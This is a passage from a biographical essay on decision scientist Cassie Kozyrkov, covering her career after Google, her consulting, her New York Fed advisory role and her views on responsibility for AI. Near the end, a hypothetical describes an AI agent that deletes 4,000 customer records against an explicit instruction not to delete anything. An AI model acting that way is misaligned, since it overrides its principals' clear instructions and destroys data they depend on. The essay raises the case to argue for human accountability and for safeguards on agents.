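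Most readers will take "founded the field" to mean more than that, and in this broader sense Pratt has the better claim. She started earlier and had a worked-out method, although the date rests on her own account and she has books to sell. Her book *Link* (Pratt, 2019) describes decision intelligence as a movement and lists more than a dozen companies, including Google, that used the name or worked on the idea. Kozyrkov founded Google's version of decision intelligence, which is roughly how the 2018 biographies describe her role.

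Pratt doesn't seem to treat Kozyrkov as a rival. In *Link*, Pratt calls her a "DI evangelist" and quotes her on why a cook needn't be an expert in microwave electronics. In a talk three years later, *Dr. Lorien Pratt on Decision Intelligence*, Pratt (2022) called her "my friend" and cited Kozyrkov's training at Google as a reason to take the field seriously.

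## Independent advising, writing and speaking since 2023

### Leaving Google

Kozyrkov left Google in the summer of 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Minutes of the regular meeting of the Innovation Advisory Council* (2023) list her as attending on 13 July as Google's Chief Decision Scientist. She had left the company by the time Jones's profile appeared in *Fortune* on 6 September.

She told Jones that outsiders sometimes took her personal opinions for Google's position. Working independently, she could argue for what she believed without worrying about the effect on an employer. She had no complaint about the company and said she had always believed it had good intentions.

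The problem was probably real. While at Google she wrote for the public under a title that made her sound like an official voice on how to use AI. Her Medium profile included the line "All views are my own". A copy of her Medium feed, *Stories by Cassie Kozyrkov*, from about a year after she left still gave her Google title, which probably made the problem worse. But people who leave on good terms and under a nondisclosure agreement rarely give a reason that would annoy their old employer, so she may have had other reasons for leaving.

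One possible reason for her departure came up in her July 2025 *Decoder* interview, when Fortt asked why she had promised herself that she wouldn't work for a company for more than ten years. She replied that they were "really getting into all the things" and told the story of the punch card costume, but neither denied making the promise nor explained it. She left Google after about nine years, so a ten-year limit may have got her thinking about leaving, but it didn't force her to go that summer.

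The timing was also good for business. ChatGPT had come out less than a year earlier, and many executives had to make decisions about AI that they felt unprepared for.

### The three plans

Kozyrkov told Jones that she would launch her first LinkedIn course, publish a book and give keynote speeches about making informed decisions. She wanted this work to help leaders think better about how they deploy AI and to help the public hold those leaders to account.

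She has clearly carried out the third plan. The speaker bureau NSB offers her for keynotes, virtual keynotes and webinars in a listing titled *Cassie Kozyrkov*, and INFORMS has published two successive biographies of her on its meetings site.

The book had probably not come out by July 2025. When Fortt introduced her, he mentioned her company and her former post at Google and summarized her ideas, but he didn't mention a book, as podcast hosts usually do when a guest has one. It is harder to tell whether the LinkedIn course went ahead, because a host would have less reason to mention it.

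She had been publishing articles since at least 2019, when Low reposted one, and she kept writing. Her 2024 Medium posts included one on how organisations could get more out of AI and another on a neurosurgeon who quit at 38 to move to the woods. In the second, she asked whether readers should be inspired by him and promised "a decision scientist's take". She also wrote about her own move in "How I navigated my biggest career transition".

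Kozyrkov also writes a Substack newsletter, *Decision Intelligence* (2025), which came out on four Wednesdays in a row in August and September 2025. One issue, on OpenAI's newest model, had the headline "GPT-5 Is Here! The Bottleneck Is You". In the others, she warned readers not to slash their AI budgets just because AI was getting cheaper, discussed the danger of AI that seems conscious, and described generative AI as a leadership test that most organisations seemed to be failing. These issues contain much less statistics than her Google course, and she wrote them mainly for people who buy AI or manage those who use it.

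NSB says that her writing has reached millions of readers and that over half a million tech professionals follow her. These are promotional figures, and someone who follows her on two sites may be counted twice. Still, a large following would help explain how she could find an audience after leaving Google.

### From Data Scientific to Kozyr

Kozyrkov's first company after Google was Data Scientific. The New York Fed's minutes list her as its chief executive on 4 October 2023 and again in December 2024. By July 2025, Fortt was introducing her as founder and chief executive of Kozyr, an AI consultancy. The change probably came in the first half of 2025, but it is unclear whether she renamed Data Scientific or started a new company.

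There is little information about the size of the business behind either name. Kozyrkov told Fortt that Halloween is a work holiday at Kozyr "so people can enjoy Halloween properly", which suggests she isn't the only person working there.

The list of clients changed along with the company's name. The earlier INFORMS biography describes Kozyrkov as an adviser "working with senior leaders at places like Lenovo, NASA, and Gucci", and NSB's listing uses the same words. The later INFORMS biography omits Lenovo and adds Spotify, Meta, Salesforce and the drug company GSK. It also makes a stronger claim, that she has "transformed" how such organisations approach AI strategy.

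| Organisation | Evidence that Kozyrkov advised it |
| --- | --- |
| New York Fed | The bank's own minutes |
| Gucci, NASA | Earlier and later biographies |
| Lenovo | Earlier biographies |
| Spotify, Meta, Salesforce, GSK | Later biography |

There is no particular reason to think she made up any of these clients. Companies don't usually announce whom they consult, and falsely naming NASA would be a foolish risk for someone whose work depends on her reputation. It is harder to tell how much she did for each client. "Working with senior leaders" could mean a year of regular meetings or one afternoon with a board, and "transformed" is a claim about results that only the client could confirm. The later biography also says that she sits on several advisory boards and invests in young companies, but the part describing this work doesn't name any.

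### The New York Fed's council

The Innovation Advisory Council is the best-documented of Kozyrkov's outside posts. Its members meet the bank's president and other senior staff three times a year to give their views on financial technology, but they have no say over the bank's policy. Kozyrkov was a member while at Google and kept her seat when she left, so the bank seems to have wanted her rather than a representative of Google.

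At the October 2023 meeting, whose theme was AI in finance and the labour market, she led the last session. According to the minutes, she told the council that leaders who adopt AI face three main decisions: identifying the objective, automating using examples, and testing criteria. This was a shortened version, for central bankers, of the method from her Google course. For a bank that wants to catch fraudulent payments, the first decision would be whether it cares more about money lost or customers affected. The second would be which past payments the system should learn from, and the third would be how many honest customers the system may block before the bank refuses to launch it.

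The discussion then covered the risks of using AI at scale without good data, the cost of AI tools and who can access them, and the need to educate consumers.

Kozyrkov has since left the council. She attended the December 2024 meeting on tokenized deposits, which are bank deposits represented as digital tokens. The New York Fed's *Minutes of the regular meeting of the Innovation Advisory Council* (2025) for 1 April, when the bank introduced four new members, doesn't list her as present. Her absence is weak evidence that she had left, because Nasdaq's Brad Peterson missed the same meeting and was still a member a year later. But the New York Fed's *Innovation Advisory Council* (2026), a membership page dated March, lists eight people, and she isn't one of them. Biographies that mention the post without dates may therefore lead readers to think she still holds it.

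### What clients pay for

Kozyrkov told Fortt that clients typically hire her when they are deciding whether to adopt an AI system. Often the company already has software that its own developers wrote by hand, and it works reasonably well. Replacing it is expensive and may make things worse.

Kozyrkov starts with the default action, as she did at Google. For most companies that means keeping the old software unless the AI system proves good enough. But some companies want to call themselves AI companies, so they default to installing AI unless someone talks them out of it. She treats this as a choice about what the company wants, not a mistake, and would rather its leaders made it openly.

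The next job is to work out what "good enough" means. In an invented example, a shop receives 10,000 customer emails a month, and its old software sends 8% of them to the wrong department. An AI system would get 5% wrong, which is 300 fewer mistakes a month. It would cost $30,000 to install and $1,000 a month more to run.

| Cost of one misdirected email | Monthly saving after running costs | Time to recover the $30,000 |
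| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $500 | 5 years |
| $20 | $5,000 | 6 months |

If a mistake only wastes a few minutes of staff time, $5 may be about right and the shop should probably keep its old software. If some of the misdirected emails come from angry customers who then shop elsewhere, $20 may be too low. The AI system is equally accurate in both rows. A data scientist can measure the 5%, but someone who knows the business has to say what a mistake costs, which depends partly on how the shop wants to treat people.

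Kozyrkov calls the mathematics, data and code a thin layer of objectivity in "a big, fat subjectivity sandwich". People see the calculation and assume there was only one right answer. They forget that someone first had to choose what was worth automating and which direction the business should take.

Fortt pointed out that a mission statement is far too general to settle such questions. Kozyrkov agreed, and said this was why delegation matters so much. A chief executive has no time to decide the details of an AI system's cybersecurity and shouldn't try. Most of the job is choosing which people or automated systems to trust with a decision, and then leaving it to them. Kozyrkov's role is to ask what is important and who can handle each piece, and to check that every piece has an owner.

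She also tries to stop clients from building things they don't need. For a long time, she said, organisations collected and moved data because they were excited that they could, like people so fascinated by the wheel that they kept improving it without asking where they wanted to go. Someone who wants to move two yards doesn't need a car, and someone who must be in the next city tomorrow should get one from a supplier instead of hiring researchers to invent it. She gave similar advice in 2018, when she worked for Google Cloud and it happened to favour her employer. She kept giving it after she left, which makes it more likely that she believes it.

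### Cheap answers and average values

The episode also went out under the title *How decision making will change when AI answers are cheap and (too) easy*, which is a fair summary of Kozyrkov's main argument since leaving Google. A decision-maker with a big question used to send it to a data science team and wait a week, with luck, or sometimes six months for an answer. The delay was annoying, but it gave the decision-maker time to realise that the question was wrong. A chatbot answers at once, so decision-makers no longer have that time.

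Her remedy is to divide the work into three stages: working out what is worth asking, getting the advice or technical help, and judging whether the result is good for you. AI has made the middle stage much easier. Kozyrkov thinks people neglect the other two, especially the first, which she calls the least comfortable.

Kozyrkov's first rule is to match the effort put into a decision to its stakes, and she warns against applying decision theory to a lunchtime sandwich. Choosing how much effort to spend is part of what psychologists call judgment, or deciding how to decide, and "I'll go with my gut" can be a perfectly good judgment. In her account, you then just work out the consequences of the setup you chose.

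She is particularly worried about people taking their values and goals from AI. If you ask a chatbot how to live the best possible life, she says, the answer will fit the average Joe. It comes from an average of the internet, which she calls the "soup of culture", or from the preferences of the engineers who built the system. If everyone uses such answers as a first draft, people's ideas will drift towards the average.

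Kozyrkov said that even excellent advice can be bad for you if the adviser has different goals. Her example was Fortt's teenage child, who was about to apply to colleges. A student who hasn't asked what college is for will end up following the culture, the internet or their father.

The solution is to give the system more detail. When Kozyrkov's feet were sore, she told an AI system when they hurt, what she was doing at the time and which shoes she had on. It suggested a different way of tying her laces, because she had been tying them too tight, and the pain went away. A general question about being as healthy as possible would not have led to that suggestion.

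The example is charming but doesn't entirely support her. She supplied the facts and the goal, which was to stop her feet hurting, but the idea of looking at her shoelaces seems to have come from the exchange with the AI. She also told Fortt that AI can help people frame a decision and find the questions they should ask themselves. So AI is making some of the work on questions easier too. The person's part is smaller than "the question" and is mostly knowing what matters to them and noticing when an answer doesn't fit.

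That second skill is difficult because chatbots sound so confident. Psychologists have found that people trust a fluent speaker more than a hesitant one, and Kozyrkov says machines can easily exploit this habit. A developer could counter it by running the same question 100 times behind the scenes and showing the user how often each answer came up. She added that consistent answers can still be wrong. If enough people online think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a system could answer "Sydney" 90 times out of 100 and report 90% confidence in a wrong answer.

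Running a question 100 times also takes about 100 times as much computing. Kozyrkov said business people often assume that a missing feature is impossible when it is possible but unprofitable. In her view, the mid-2025 AI agents that could carry out tasks on a computer, such as OpenAI's Operator, performed below their potential because running them well was too expensive. Customers can check such a claim only if a company shows them the more expensive version, so it is better as a question to ask a supplier than as an explanation for every disappointing product.

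### Who is responsible for what AI does

Since 2023, Kozyrkov has also spoken about who is to blame for what technology does. She told Jones that it is easy to think of technology as autonomous, but that there are "people behind that technology making very subjective decisions, with or without skill". She returned to the theme in January 2026 in Unblinded's *Former Google Chief Decision Scientist Cassie Kozyrkov on AI*, an episode of Sean Callagy's podcast. According to its description, the episode dismantles the myth of "autonomous AI" and challenges leaders to become "better wishers".

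People remain responsible for a system that runs without supervision, just as they do for a landmine. A mine may explode years after the soldier who buried it went home, with nobody operating it. The blame falls on the people who designed, ordered and laid it, not on the mine, even though none of them knew who would step on it. Similarly, a company can't excuse an AI system's decision by pointing out that no employee made it, or that the system is too complicated to understand, because someone still chose to release the system.

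This leaves open which person to blame, since hundreds may have worked on one system. The three decisions Kozyrkov described to the New York Fed help a little, because one can ask who set the objective, who chose the examples and who approved the tests. Writing down how you reached an important decision and what you knew at the time, a habit she recommended to Jones, also helps. Without that record, it is hard to tell afterwards whether a decision was sensible or careless, because either kind can turn out well or badly.

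The talk of wishing resembles stories in which a genie grants exactly what someone asks for, with disastrous results because the person asked for the wrong thing. On this view, the danger lies in the unskilled wisher. This describes many failures well, such as when a team asks for 80% accuracy and gets a system that rejects every wine.

But AI agents sometimes act against clear instructions. Suppose a manager tells an agent to tidy up a customer database without deleting anything, and it deletes 4,000 records that it judged to be clutter. Training the manager to give better instructions would not have saved the records, because the agent understood the instruction and did something else.

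I think this objection defeats only half of Kozyrkov's position. The other half, that responsibility lies with people, still holds. If anything, a developer who sells an agent that ignores clear instructions is more responsible than one whose customers gave the agent bad instructions. Kozyrkov's comparison of training examples to textbooks suggests examining the training, because what a system learned there may differ from what its user later tells it. But most of the leaders she addresses buy their AI from someone else and never see the training, so besides giving clear instructions, they need to limit what the agent can access, keep copies of anything it could destroy, and be able to stop it.

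Kozyrkov is not known to have replied publicly to this objection. Fortt didn't raise it, and when agents came up in their conversation she talked about what they cost to run. The closest thing to an answer is in the New York Fed's October 2023 minutes, which record that her session discussed training trusted people to act as safety nets for all tools. It isn't clear from the minutes whose idea that was. Such training would help with the deleted records only if the trusted person had to approve each deletion beforehand, which would also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.
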